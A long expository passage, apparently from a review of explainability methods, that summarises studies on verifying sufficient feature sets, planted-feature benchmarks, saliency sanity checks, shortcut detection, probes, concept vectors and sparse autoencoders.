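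If m units are undecided, they can have 2ᵐ combinations, and probably no method avoids this growth in every case. Checking a network is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as a large class of search problems for which nobody knows a fast general method. One such problem is finding true-or-false values that satisfy a long list of conditions such as "A or B or not C". A network can encode this list by using its inputs as the values and its units to test the conditions, so that its label changes only if some input satisfies them all. A verifier that was fast on every network would therefore solve every problem of this kind quickly.

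*VERIX* (Wu, Wu and Barrett, 2022) builds a sufficient set by going through the features one by one. It releases a feature if the verifier proves that the label stays the same when that feature and all those already released vary together. Otherwise, it keeps the feature and records the verifier's counterexample. In the paper's nine-feature illustration, it keeps the fourth, fifth and eighth features and releases the rest. For a handwritten "2", it keeps some black background pixels, because whitening them could turn the digit into a 0 or a 3.

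Removing any feature from the resulting set would break the guarantee, but going through the features in another order might have given a smaller set. Finding the smallest set is harder still and can take exponentially many calls to the verifier.

Neural additive models make this manageable. They add up the outputs of small networks that each receive one feature:

f(x) = β₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + …

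*Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models* (Bassan, Elboher and colleagues, 2026) uses a verifier to bound how far each feature could lower the total, and then releases the features with the smallest effects first. Suppose the total is 5 above the threshold and four features could lower it by at most 1, 2, 3 and 6. Releasing the first two could lower the total by 3, which keeps it above the threshold, but releasing the third as well could lower it by 6. The third and fourth features are therefore a smallest sufficient set. However, a neural additive model cannot represent combinations of features, like the two coins whose tosses predict the label only together.

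Refaeli, Elboher and colleagues later allowed each small network to receive several features (*Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?*, 2026). They prove that finding the smallest sufficient set then becomes as hard as it is for networks in general, even if the number of features per small network is capped. But if the features fall into small, separate groups that don't interact with each other, the number of verifier calls grows only in proportion to the size of the model.

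For models without such groups, they use a stricter definition of sufficiency, in which a released feature may take a different value in each small network. Suppose two small networks share a feature and contribute −2 and 3 when it is 0, and 3 and −2 when it is 1. The total is 1 either way, so releasing the feature is safe. Under the stricter definition, both could contribute −2 at once, for a total of −4, so the feature has to stay in the set. The guarantee still holds, but the set may be larger than necessary.

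Refaeli and colleagues tested both approaches on nine tables of data. On all nine, using separate groups gave smaller sets on average than one-by-one removal. On the HELOC credit records, these sets contained 21% of the features instead of 55% or more, and each took about 12 minutes to compute instead of 50. The stricter definition gave the smallest sets on only four of the nine tables. None of this yet applies to ordinary image networks.

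### Checking for shortcuts

A proof that some features are sufficient doesn't show that the network ignores the others. In the first example, the lung's edge is also sufficient by itself, because e = 0.8 is above the threshold. A team given this explanation would see only the intended feature, although the network would flag any patient with a drain.

The range over which pixels can vary also matters. If each pixel can change by only a tenth of its scale, a clearly visible drain remains visible in every image the verifier checks. A proof that the label stays the same when the drain's pixels vary this much therefore doesn't show that it would stay the same if the drain were removed.

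A high attribution score is still a useful hint about what to check. If the drain scores highly, the team can count how often drains occur with and without a collapsed lung. This requires labelled X-rays but no explanation method. A strong association makes the drain a possible shortcut. Without a strong association, the drain may be a suppressor. *Feature salience* (2026) stresses that attribution alone cannot distinguish a shortcut from a suppressor. In its experiments, networks trained on images with a watermark unrelated to the label did equally well on images without the watermark.

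Some suppressors can make predictions worse. If x₂ recorded different noise at a new hospital, x₁ − x₂ would contain the noise from both measurements and predict the label less accurately than x₁ alone. The team should therefore test every feature the network uses, including those unrelated to the label, by changing it and rerunning the network.

A low score is weaker evidence, because the drain's gradient in the first example was zero.

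## Experiments with planted features

Attribution methods are hard to test on an ordinary network because nobody knows for certain which features it uses. Researchers therefore build datasets in which they know which features predict the label. They train a network on such a dataset, confirm that it uses those features, and score each method by how well it finds them.

Confirming that a network uses the planted features matters because it can classify well without using all of them. In *AttributionLab*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023) designed images with relevant objects both in the centre and at the edge. Their network classified every training image correctly but used only the objects at the edge. An attribution method that highlighted only those objects would be correct, but would score poorly if it were expected to highlight all the relevant objects.

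Zhang and colleagues avoid the problem by setting the network's weights by hand. One of their networks recognises certain colours, counts the pixels of each and outputs the most common one, so every pixel in the coloured patches matters equally. DeepSHAP, a version of SHAP for deep networks, highlighted the right pixels but gave some positive scores and others negative ones, even when the pixels were close together and similar in colour. Most researchers still train their networks, because a hand-built network may differ from trained ones in ways that affect the scores.

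### Tables of numbers

*How Good Neural Networks Interpretation Methods Really Are?* (Passemiers, Folco and colleagues, 2023) compares 20 methods on five artificial data sets. In four of them, each of the 1,000 samples has variables with random values between 0 and 1. Only two to six variables affect the label, and the researchers added irrelevant ones until there were 2,048 in total. In the RING data, the label is positive if the first two variables give a point inside a ring:

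|√((x₀ − 0.5)² + (x₁ − 0.5)²) − 0.35| ≤ 0.1151

In the XOR data, the label is positive if one of the first two variables is above 0.5 and the other below, much like the two coin tosses earlier. The fifth data set is confounded: seven variables influence the label, and 74 others correlate with it only indirectly, for example because they share a cause with it.

Each method ranks the variables. If p of them are truly relevant, its score is the share of those p that it puts in the top p places. These are the averages over all the numbers of variables tested:

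| Method | RING | XOR | RING and XOR combined | Confounded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 100% | 54.5% | 88.8% | 21.4% |
| Shapley values of a random forest | 100% | 40.2% | 81.7% | 28.6% |
| mRMR | 100% | 12.5% | 81.7% | 16.7% |
| LassoNet | 34.8% | 81.8% | 44.6% | 14.3% |
| Saliency map (gradient of a network) | 25.8% | 53.8% | 35.0% | 14.3% |
| Integrated gradients of a network | 24.2% | 53.0% | 35.4% | 14.3% |
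| Shapley values of a network | 23.5% | 52.3% | 35.4% | 16.7% |

On RING, ranking the variables at random would score about 18%, because the average includes easy cases with only two or four variables. The attribution methods scored only slightly higher.

Random forests and mRMR did well on RING because each relevant variable is informative by itself. For example, a point with x₀ below 0.03 is too close to the edge of the square to be in the ring. On XOR, neither variable is informative alone. Three well-chosen questions would classify every point, but a decision tree chooses each question by how well that question alone separates the classes, so the relevant variables have no advantage when it chooses the first one. LassoNet trains on all the variables together before it drops any, so it can learn the combination first.

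The best score on the confounded data was 28.6%, or two of the seven causes. No method separated causes well from variables that merely correlate with the label. DeepPINK, which trains a network on variables and their knockoffs, ranked none of the seven causes in its top seven.

The low scores for attribution may be due more to the networks than to the attribution methods. The networks had only two hidden layers of 16 units and learned from fewer than 700 samples each. On RING, their AUC was close to 0.5 once there were more than 32 variables. As Passemiers and colleagues acknowledge, no attribution method can find the relevant features if the network hasn't learned to use them. Their benchmark is a good reason to try random forests or mRMR on small tables with many irrelevant variables, but it is weak evidence about attribution on networks that have learned their task.

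In *Post-Hoc Feature Selection Layer for Neural Networks Interpretability*, Suwa, Silveira e Silva and Grisci (2026) tested trained networks. Their own method adds a layer in front of a trained network, with one weight for each input. They freeze the network and train only the new weights, with a LASSO-like penalty.

On an XOR problem with 50 inputs, the network was right 99.9% of the time, and every method ranked the two relevant inputs highest in every run. On a second problem, 30 of the 100 inputs were relevant. The existing attribution methods ranked 96% to 99% of these in the top 30, compared with 90.6% for the new layer. Attribution can therefore work well on tabular data, although 50 or 100 inputs are much easier to search than 2,048. Suwa and colleagues designed their layer for tabular data and say it doesn't suit images.

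### Comparing trained and untrained networks

One early test for images needed no planted feature. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) reasoned that if a map shows what a network has learned, it should change when the network has learned something else, or nothing. They replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output backwards, and compared the maps for the same image. They also trained networks on shuffled labels. Those networks memorised more than 95% of their training examples but did no better than chance on new ones.

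The plain gradient and GradCAM passed both tests. GradCAM takes the gradient at the network's last convolutional layer and produces a coarser map. Guided BackProp failed. It traces the gradient back through the network and sets negative values to zero on the way, which gives clean, attractive maps. Those maps stayed almost the same however many layers were random, and they looked much like the output of an edge detector, a simple program that traces outlines without using a network.

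With integrated gradients, randomizing the top layers completely changed the pattern of positive and negative scores, but the outline of the bird in the picture was still visible because the method multiplies each gradient by the pixel's difference from the baseline. Adebayo and colleagues warn that an analyst could mistake a map from a network trained on random labels for a sensible explanation.

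Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, reply that the choice of images explains part of this. A picture of a handwritten digit contains only the digit, so the maps of a trained and an untrained network may both highlight it and look alike, even if the method is perfect.

Yona and Greenfeld designed tasks in which the right map should look different. In one, a digit appears beside a rectangle or a circle, and one network learns to name the digit while another learns the shape. In another, each image contains two photographs and only one of them determines the label. Guided BackProp now passed as easily as the plain gradient, and both highlighted the relevant object.

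Guided BackProp therefore depends on the network to some extent, and the original test was too strict to justify rejecting it altogether. But users mostly look at ordinary pictures with one main object, and its map of such a picture would look much the same if the network had learned nothing. Passing the test is also weak evidence that a method works, because a map can change with the network and still highlight the wrong features.

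### Forcing a network to use a feature

In *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021) found a way to guarantee that a network uses the planted feature. They start with images of two similar bird species and keep each label with probability r, flipping it otherwise, so no network can expect an accuracy above the larger of r and 1 − r from the birds alone. With r = 0.5, the birds carry no information about the new labels. They then alter part of every image with a positive label, for example by adding a watermark. Any network that does much better than 50% on new images must be using the altered region.

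Researchers trained 100 networks on images with five kinds of alteration: watermarks, blurring, noise, and changes of brightness or hue. Seventy of the networks reached an accuracy above 95%. A correct attribution map should put nearly all of its attribution inside the region where alterations occur. SHAP came closest, with 69% on average, but the region covered 40% of the image, so random scores would have put 40% there. The maps were better at showing the presence of a watermark than its absence, although the network relied on its absence to give a negative answer. SHAP was also worse at detecting faint watermarks than obvious ones, although people most need help with faint cues.

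Zhou and colleagues ran a similar test on beer reviews. They gave the reviews random labels, then changed every "a", "an" and "the" to "the" in reviews labeled positive and to "a" in those labeled negative. The network classified more than 97% of new reviews correctly, which it could only do by using these words.

The network's attention mechanism gave each word a weight when combining the words into a summary of the review. The decisive words made up 7.9% of the text and received 8.6% of the attention. Their average share of attention over 11 training runs was 10.3%. People often read these weights as a measure of importance, which would have been badly misleading here.

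Models with a selector network, like those described earlier, did much better on this task. Zhou and colleagues then made a version in which the articles in one half of each review predicted the label and those in the other half were random. The selectors now often chose random articles as well, so someone reading the selection would think the classifier relied on those words too.

### Known and unknown shortcuts

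*Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) tests whether explanations help a team that doesn't already suspect a shortcut, and so doesn't know what to look for in a map. The researchers used X-rays of hands and knees and photographs of dogs. In each experiment they added one cue to the training images of a single class: a hospital tag, a stripe pattern or a blurred background.

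To confirm that a network had learned the cue, they took images without the cue that the network had assigned to other classes, added the cue, and counted how many answers switched to the cue's class. They called a network a shortcut network if more than 85% switched, and a clean network if fewer than 10% switched for every cue.

They then ran both kinds of network on images with the tag and compared each attribution map with an ideal map that marked only the tag. The similarity measure is 1 for identical images and close to 0 for unrelated ones. SmoothGrad, one of the four methods, averages the gradients computed on several noisy copies of the image.

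| Similarity to a map of the tag | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients | Guided BackProp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand X-rays, shortcut network | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Hand X-rays, clean network | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| Dogs, shortcut network | 0.71 | 0.76 | 0.79 | 0.88 |
| Dogs, clean network | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.77 | 0.81 |

All four methods highlighted the tag when the network relied on it, but they also highlighted it for clean networks. For the dog photographs, the plain gradient matched the tag slightly better for the clean network than for the shortcut network. Guided BackProp scored highest for both shortcut and clean networks. That fits the 2018 result, because a method that mostly traces outlines will mark a sharp-edged tag whether or not the network uses it. None of the methods reliably revealed the blurred background.

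To imitate a team that doesn't know about the tag, Adebayo and colleagues compared the maps of shortcut and clean networks on images without the tag. For hand X-rays, the similarity was 0.35 to 0.39 for three methods and 0.75 for Guided BackProp. As a rule of thumb, they count 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity, so most of the maps did differ. They still conclude that the maps would not have warned the team. A team with only one network has no clean one to compare it with, and a map that doesn't show the tag doesn't indicate what is wrong.

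The study also tested TCAV, which takes example images of a concept and measures how much the network's output depends on that concept. When the researchers supplied examples, TCAV detected the tag and the stripes but not the blur, and it gave no false positives on clean networks. It can't detect a concept unless someone thinks to supply examples of it.

In an experiment with 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model before, participants rated from 1 to 5 how willing they would be to recommend a dog classifier. The researchers warned only some of them about possible shortcuts. For the shortcut network, these were the median ratings:

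| Explanation shown | Not warned | Warned |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 3 | 3 |
| Training images with most influence on the answer | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 3 | 2 |

The explanations made people somewhat more doubtful, but only those given both a warning and TCAV clearly rejected the network. Someone who already suspects a tag can test for it more directly than with any of these explanations, by adding the tag to some images and counting how many answers change. The researchers used this test to find out which networks had learned the shortcut.

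Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues object in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) that the similarity scores are hard to interpret and that explanations contain more information than the study suggests. For each planted cue, they trained 100 shortcut networks and 100 clean ones to recognise simple drawn shapes. They then trained another classifier to tell from a single explanation which kind of network had produced it, using 70 networks of each kind for training and the other 30 of each for testing.

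With maps from integrated gradients, the classifier was right in 72% to 83% of cases on one set of flat shapes and in 99% to 100% on a set of three-dimensional scenes, compared with 50% for guessing. On the scenes, it was nearly as accurate for images from unaffected classes without the cue, where the researchers could see nothing unusual in the maps. They conclude that explanations often contain information about shortcuts that people can't see, but they didn't test this on people.

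This is good evidence that the information exists, but it doesn't yet give a team a way to find an unknown shortcut. The classifier learned from 70 networks that had the same shortcut it was meant to detect, so a team would have to know the shortcut already to train it. A useful next test would be to train such a classifier on some cues and try it on others.

### Searching for shortcuts automatically

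When the user doesn't already suspect a particular shortcut, several recent methods can search the data or the explanations for possible shortcuts. Some then test whether the network uses them.

*UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) does this for text. A language model reads training examples without their labels and proposes surface patterns, each written as a short piece of code that returns true or false for any text. The program keeps patterns that correlate with the same label in two separate parts of the data. It then checks whether the classifier wrongly predicts that label unusually often on texts that contain the pattern but have a different label.

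For each remaining pattern, a language model rewrites texts to remove the pattern without changing the correct label, and a second language model checks the rewrites. If the classifier's probability for the associated label falls enough on average, UNMASK counts the pattern as a shortcut that the classifier uses.

Ravuru and Srivastava tried this on MNLI, a collection of sentence pairs. The classifier has to decide whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. They planted no features, but earlier research had already established some of the shortcuts in these data, such as treating "not" as a sign of contradiction, and UNMASK rediscovered them. It confirmed nine of its ten patterns for BERT, a widely used language network, and six for RoBERTa, a more thoroughly trained successor.

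In one pattern, the first sentence contained "always" or "every" and the second contained "never" or "no". The odds of a contradiction were ten times higher when this pattern was present, but neither network used it. A team that looked only at correlations in the data would have put it near the top of its list of features the networks might use.

The experiments also used two collections of film reviews, where the patterns were words such as "wonderful" that do express the reviewer's opinion. UNMASK tested 13 of these patterns and correctly confirmed none. This is a mild test, because an edit that removes one word of praise and keeps the review positive will usually leave or add other praise, so the classifier's answer is unlikely to change.

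Retraining the networks using the results provides better evidence. On HANS, a test in which word overlap between the sentences is misleading, BERT's accuracy rose from 52% to 65% after training that compensated for the confirmed shortcuts. Ravuru and Srivastava describe UNMASK's limits. It can't find a shortcut, such as writing style, that nobody can express as a simple rule. Its edits may also change other things, and they often remove several patterns at once, so the measured effect of each pattern may be too large. People who checked 100 of the edited texts found that 94 still had the correct label.

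Bolaños, Ferrer and Fuentes (2026), in *Uncovering Shortcut Learning in Audio Classifiers by Discovering Recurring Concepts*, search a classifier's explanations for recurring concepts. They trained classifiers on recordings in which the target sound always came with a second sound, such as applause with laughter. Their method silences short segments to find the moments that most affect the classifier's output, then gives only those moments to six audio-language models, which describe the sounds. Another language model collects the recurring descriptions, and the method keeps those on which at least three of the six models agree.

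To find out which shortcuts the networks had really learned, the researchers tested each one on recordings with and without the second sound. Accuracy here is the average of the shares of target and other recordings that the network classified correctly:

| Target and second sound | Accuracy with second sound | Accuracy without it | What the method reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applause and laughter | 94% | 87% | Laughter |
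| Bird and wind | 89% | 71% | Continuous sound |
| Car and male speech | 90% | 77% | Male speech |
| Liquid and female speech | 85% | 58% | Speaking |
| Dog and clock | 79% | 80% | No clock |

The method named three of the four learned shortcuts and described the fourth vaguely. It also correctly left out the clock, which the network had not learned to use. Without the confirmation step, the researchers would have counted this omission as a failure.

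Bolaños and colleagues report no false alarms for the dog network or for the five networks trained without the second sounds. Six cases are so few that this result is still compatible with a false-alarm rate of up to 39%. The scoring was also generous, because it ignored extra descriptions. For the clean applause network, the method reported "Beep" and "Explosion" as well as applause. The researchers attribute the beeps to music that the method had cut into short pieces, and the explosions to models misidentifying the applause. Someone who didn't know the network was clean would have had to investigate both.

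Ibarra, Cantu and colleagues (2025), in *Gradient-based Model Shortcut Detection for Time Series Classification*, use a much simpler method for series of measurements such as heart recordings. They planted a spike at the first point of every training example in one class and did not change the test data. On one data set of hand movements, this lowered a network's test accuracy from 90% to 49%. The spike clearly misled the network on 24 of the 40 data sets they tried.

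For each class, the method averages the gradient of the training error at each time point t and takes the absolute value, δₜ. The score is the largest of these divided by their sum:

score = max δₜ / Σ δₜ

A score near 1 means that the network is sensitive almost only to one moment. With a threshold of 0.15, the method detected 19 of the 24 planted spikes in the right class. It flagged none of the 24 networks trained on the original data, but in four of the networks with a spike, it also flagged the class without one.

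Ibarra and colleagues don't say how they chose the threshold of 0.15, and the highest score from a clean network was 0.146. If they chose the threshold after seeing these scores, the absence of false alarms is weak evidence about how often they would occur on new data. The method would also miss a shortcut that affects seven time points equally, however strongly the network relied on it, because the formula limits the score in that case to 1/7, or about 0.14.

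### Planted and natural shortcuts

Most planted cues are simpler than the shortcuts that networks learn from real data. A planted hospital tag or spike sits in one place, looks the same every time and appears with every training example of its class. A natural cue may vary in appearance, cover the whole input and accompany the label only some of the time. The network may also combine it with the intended feature.

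One example is the detectors that banks and other companies use to reject synthetic speech when identifying customers by voice. According to *Speaker-Invariant Representation Learning for Spoofing Detection via Gradient Reversal* (2026), programs that generate speech often produce a characteristic voice, and a detector can learn to recognise that voice instead of the traces that synthesis leaves in the sound. The voice is present throughout the recording, so a map of the most important moments could not separate it from those traces. Of the planted cues, the blurred background is the most similar to such a voice, and attribution did worst on it.

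In a 2021 study cited by Adebayo and colleagues, Bastings and others planted shortcuts in text and found that how well an attribution method works depends on the task, the type of shortcut and other properties of the data. A method's score on bird photographs is therefore a poor guide to its performance on X-rays.

A failure in such an experiment is more informative than a success. Finding an obvious tag does not show that a method would find subtler cues, but a method that misses the tag in a network known to use it should not be trusted to find them. Zhou and colleagues recommend that developers first try their method on networks that are certain to use a known feature. The hospital team could do this with its own X-rays by shuffling the labels and drawing a tube on every image now labelled positive. It could then repeat the training with fainter and fainter tubes to learn how visible a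 drain has to be for the method to find it.

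## Experiments on tools that read a network's internal representations

An attribution map can mark the middle of an X-ray without showing whether the network has an internal signal for drains. To look for one, researchers record the network's activations, the numbers its units output for a given input. A layer with 768 units turns an X-ray into a list of 768 numbers, or one such list for each part of the image. If the network has learned to detect drains, the lists for X-rays with drains should differ consistently from the lists for X-rays without them.

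### Probes

To train a probe, researchers leave the network unchanged, collect the activations h for inputs with known properties, and fit weights w and an offset b so that

w · h + b

is high for inputs that have the property and low for the others. If the probe also separates new inputs, the activations contain information about the property. Researchers usually keep probes linear, as here, because a more powerful probe might work out the property by itself. Even a linear probe can succeed for uninteresting reasons. *Amnesic Probing* (2020) describes earlier experiments in which probes often did well at predicting arbitrary labels attached to words, because the activations identify the word and the probe can learn its label.

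Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues (2026), in *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP*, attached 17 linear probes to successive stages of a network pretrained on chest X-rays and medical text. They trained each probe to detect collapsed lungs and measured its confidence as the distance between its predicted probability and 0.5. Confidence stayed low through the first 13 stages, then rose to between 0.35 and 0.41 for patients with a collapsed lung but stayed below 0.25 for the others. In earlier experiments with planted cues, compact objects such as a red square had affected confidence in late layers, while noise spread over the whole image had affected it in early ones. The researchers therefore interpret the late rise as a sign that the network relies on chest drains, which are used to treat collapsed lungs.

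This is weak evidence because confidence also rose for patients with a collapsed lung and no drain, so the rise may come from the collapsed lung itself. The final probe's AUC was 0.840 with drains and 0.812 without, a much smaller gap than Oakden-Rayner and colleagues measured. The drain labels were also unreliable. Three of the five images that the researchers inspected showed a drain despite the label "no drain". Training a probe to detect drains would have been more direct, but it still would not have shown whether the diagnosis depends on them.

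### Information that the network does not use

Suppose a layer has two activations. The first, h₁, measures how visible the lung's edge is, and the second, h₂, measures how visible a drain is. The rest of the network uses only h₁ to make its diagnosis. A probe on this layer detects drains perfectly, even though they don't affect the diagnosis. This could easily happen in pretrained networks, because their earlier training may have taught them to represent many properties that the current task doesn't need.

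Researchers test for use by ablating the information inside the network. In the example, they would set h₂ to 0 and find that the diagnosis stays the same. In a real layer, the information usually lies along a direction that combines many units. If v is that direction, with length 1, they replace h with

h̃ = h − (h · v) v

In amnesic probing, researchers train a linear probe to detect a property, remove the information the probe uses from the network's representation, and repeat with a new probe to remove whatever linear information is left. They then measure how well the network still does its task. The finding, as summarized in *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026), is that how well a probe detects a property need not correlate with how much the task depends on it.

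In activation patching, researchers copy activations from one input into the network while it processes another, and check whether the output changes accordingly. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) applies this to image networks that count objects. In the last layer, probes could extract the count from the activations belonging to the objects, but patching those activations didn't affect the answer. In the middle layers, patching them changed the answer even though probes could extract little information about the count, so a failed probe doesn't show that a layer is irrelevant.

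*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) explains that ablation assumes the procedure removes only the intended property. If drains and ribs share a direction, removing it might change the diagnosis by removing information about the ribs. Researchers should at least compare the result with the effect of removing a random direction.

### Concept activation vectors

Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, measure a network's sensitivity to a concept without removing anything. The user supplies example images of the concept, such as stripes, and a set of random images. A linear classifier learns to separate the activations of the two sets. The direction perpendicular to its boundary, pointing towards the concept, is the concept activation vector v. The sensitivity of a class score f for one image is

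S = ∇f · v

where ∇f is the gradient of the score with respect to the activations. The TCAV score is the share of the images in a class for which S is positive. It ignores the size of S, so a concept that raises the zebra score by a tiny amount in every zebra picture gets the maximum score of 1.

Even a meaningless set of examples produces a vector and a score. Kim and colleagues therefore repeat the procedure, typically 500 times, with different batches of random images, and accept a concept only if its scores differ significantly from 0.5.

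Researchers tested TCAV on pictures of zebras, taxis and cucumbers, some with a word printed at the bottom. They trained four networks on sets that differed in how often the word matched the picture, then ran the networks on pictures without words to find out which cue each one relied on. For taxis, all four relied mainly on the picture, and the picture's TCAV score was high. For cucumbers, the networks relied more on the picture when the words were less reliable, and the picture's score rose too. Fifty people tried to identify the more important cue from attribution maps of two of the networks. They were right 52% of the time, when guessing would give 50%, and were very confident about as often when wrong as when right.

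Later work found the scores less stable. *On The Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* (2025) points out that the vector depends on which random images the user draws and on chance in training the linear classifier. *ICON decomposition* (2026) reports that small changes to the concept examples can change the scores substantially, and that scores are often inconsistent between neighbouring layers. A concept's score also includes the contribution of any concept that appears alongside it. If most example X-rays with drains come from one ward, the vector may partly represent that ward's scanner.

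The vector can also point the wrong way because of suppressor variables. Suppose one activation is a₁ = drain + noise and another is a₂ = the same noise. The best linear classifier for drains computes a₁ − a₂, so the concept vector points along (1, −1). If the network's output is a₁ + a₂, adding a drain raises it by 1. But the gradient is (1, 1), and its dot product with (1, −1) is zero, so the method would wrongly indicate that drains have no effect on the output. Taking the average activations with a drain and subtracting the average without one gives (1, 0), which is the direction a drain moves the activations and yields the correct sensitivity.

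In *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026) compared directions computed as a difference of averages with directions taken from a probe. They used pictures of birds, and in the training pictures the background always matched the type of bird. They trained the final classifier with a penalty on its sensitivity to the background. Its accuracy on the worst combination of bird and background was about 90% when the penalty used the difference of averages and about 80% when it used a probe's direction.

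### Sparse autoencoders

Probes and concept vectors work only for properties that somebody has thought of and collected examples for. A sparse autoencoder needs no examples of a concept. It relies on the hypothesis that a network represents more features than it has units by giving each feature its own direction in the space of activations, with only a few features present in any one input. A single unit then responds to several unrelated things. The autoencoder tries to recover the separate features by rewriting the activations h in terms of a larger set of units z:

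z = ReLU(W_enc h + b_enc)  
ĥ = W_dec z + b_dec

ReLU sets negative values to zero. Each column of W_dec is the direction that belongs to one unit, and ĥ is the reconstruction. Training adjusts both sets of weights and offsets to minimise

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σ |zⱼ|

averaged over many inputs. The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second penalises activity in z, as the LASSO penalises weights, so that most units stay at zero for any given input. A larger λ leaves fewer units active but makes the reconstruction worse. Some versions drop the penalty and limit the number of active units directly. Afterwards, a person or a language model looks at the inputs on which a unit is most active and gives it a name.

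This objective rewards units that reconstruct the activations, whether or not the rest of the network uses them. It does not depend on the label or the network's answer.

### Known features and random directions

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, tested whether good reconstruction means that an autoencoder has found the true features. They invented 3,200 features, each a random direction in 100-dimensional space, and built artificial activations by adding up about 20 of them at a time. As in real networks, some features were far more common than others. They gave each of four leading autoencoder designs 3,200 units and a target of 20 active units, to match the data.

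All four designs explained about 71% of the variance in the activations, which would usually count as reasonably good, but three of them recovered only 7–9% of the features. The fourth, TopK, which keeps a fixed number of the most active units for every input, recovered 43%. The features they recovered were almost all among the most common. When all features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9%, but one of the other designs recovered just 3 of the 3,200 features. An auditor would therefore be most likely to miss a rare cue, such as a mark that one scanner leaves on a few images.

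Korznikov and colleagues compared trained autoencoders with partly random ones on a real language model, where nobody knows the true features. In their strongest baseline, each unit's direction started at random and had to stay close to its initial direction.

| Measure | Trained | Partly random |
|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Interpretability: can a language model predict from a unit's description when it is active? | 0.90 | 0.87 |
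| Probing: can a few units detect a concept such as sentiment? | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Editing: does changing units alter one fact and leave others alone? | 0.72 | 0.73 |

The last three scores are meant to show that the units are meaningful, but they barely differ between the two. With more than 70,000 units, some will match any given concept by chance.

The baseline was not entirely random, though. "Close" meant a cosine similarity of at least 0.8, so a direction could turn by up to 37 degrees, which is enough to learn a good deal. When the directions were fixed, one design still explained 58% of the variance, and the editing score fell to between 0.57 and 0.62. Training does achieve something, but the usual scores are poor evidence of how much. Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of these evaluations, not a verdict on sparse autoencoders.

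A unit with a convincing name may also fail to respond to many examples of what it is named for. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, had a language model write new texts similar to those that activate a unit. Of 1,347 units that scored well on interpretability, 82 responded to half or fewer of the new texts, and 23 to a fifth or fewer. People judged that most of the new texts that failed to activate a unit were indistinguishable from its real examples. In autoencoders with more units, the units responded to a smaller share of the new texts on average. If a unit called "chest drain" does not activate on an X-ray, the network may still have detected a drain.

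### Knockoffs for autoencoder units

Among tens of thousands of units, many will correlate with any label by chance. *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (Enkhbayar, 2025) addresses this problem with the knockoff procedure, which compares each variable with a fake copy. The procedure was applied to the 512 most active of 32,768 units from a small language model, using 4,096 sentences from film reviews labelled positive or negative. At a target false discovery rate of 10%, it selected 129 units.

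The procedure's guarantee depends on the copies having the right distribution. Enkhbayar generated them from a Gaussian distribution, which can't reproduce unit activity that is never negative and often exactly zero, so the true rate of false selections could be higher than 10%. The procedure also limits only false selections, not missed ones, so it doesn't support Enkhbayar's conclusion that the other 75% of the units carry no relevant signal.

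For an auditor, a bigger limitation is that a unit can pass because it is related to the label, even if the network ignores the unit. Guo, Li and Chen (2026) prove in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* that, in general, no statistic of recorded activations and outputs determines the effect of changing a unit. The recordings cover only some directions in activation space, so two networks can agree on every recording and still respond differently to a change in another direction.

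The network's gradient supplies the missing information. In experiments on four pairs of language models and autoencoders, Guo and colleagues set single units to zero and recorded whether the score of the correct answer rose or fell. When the score changed, gradients had predicted the direction in 91–97% of cases and probes in only 17–35%. The probes did worse than chance perhaps partly because they used only the activations at the last word, and so predicted no change for units that were active only at earlier words.

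### Suppressing units and attention heads

Sharma (2026), in *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders*, tested units derived from an image classifier that sorted photographs of aircraft into 70 families with 92.2% accuracy. The classifier's last stage divides each photograph into a 7 × 7 grid and produces 768 activations for each cell, which an autoencoder converted into 8,192 units. Sharma picked eight units that seemed to respond to recognisable parts, such as landing gear, cabin windows or biplane struts, and for each one took the 50 grid cells where it was most active.

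For each of these cells, Sharma blurred the 3 × 3 block around it in the photograph. In a separate test, Sharma left the photograph unchanged, set the unit to zero in all 49 cells, converted the result back into ordinary activations, and ran the rest of the network on them.

| Change | Predictions that changed | Fall in the correct family's score |
|---|---|---|
| Blur the region that the unit marks | 22.0% | 4.50 |
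| Blur a random region | 4.5% | 1.07 |
| Suppress the unit | 0% | 0.10 |
| Suppress a random unit | 0% | 0.00 |

The marked regions clearly mattered, but a random region may be mostly sky, so blurring a random part of the aircraft would have been a stricter comparison. Suppressing individual units had very little effect. Several units may carry the same evidence, so the others compensate when one is missing, just as ablating the lung's edge changed nothing when a drain was also visible. The blur also destroys everything in nine cells, including details the chosen unit never responded to, which may explain its larger effect. Suppressing whole groups of related units, as Sharma suggests for future work, would help distinguish these explanations. The study tested only eight hand-picked units, so it doesn't show how the other 8,184 behave.

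Muhumuza and Kalenzi (2026), in *Spurious Attention Heads in Vision Transformers*, looked for a shortcut in attention heads. A vision transformer cuts an image into patches, and its attention heads combine information from them, with each head giving every patch a weight. One of the 144 heads in one such network often put much of its weight on text in the top left corner of chest X-rays. In 123 of 200 images, it gave the corner more than twice as much weight as the centre. When they painted over the text with realistic tissue, the head's weight on the lungs rose by a factor of 1.52 in those 123 images and hardly changed in the other 77.

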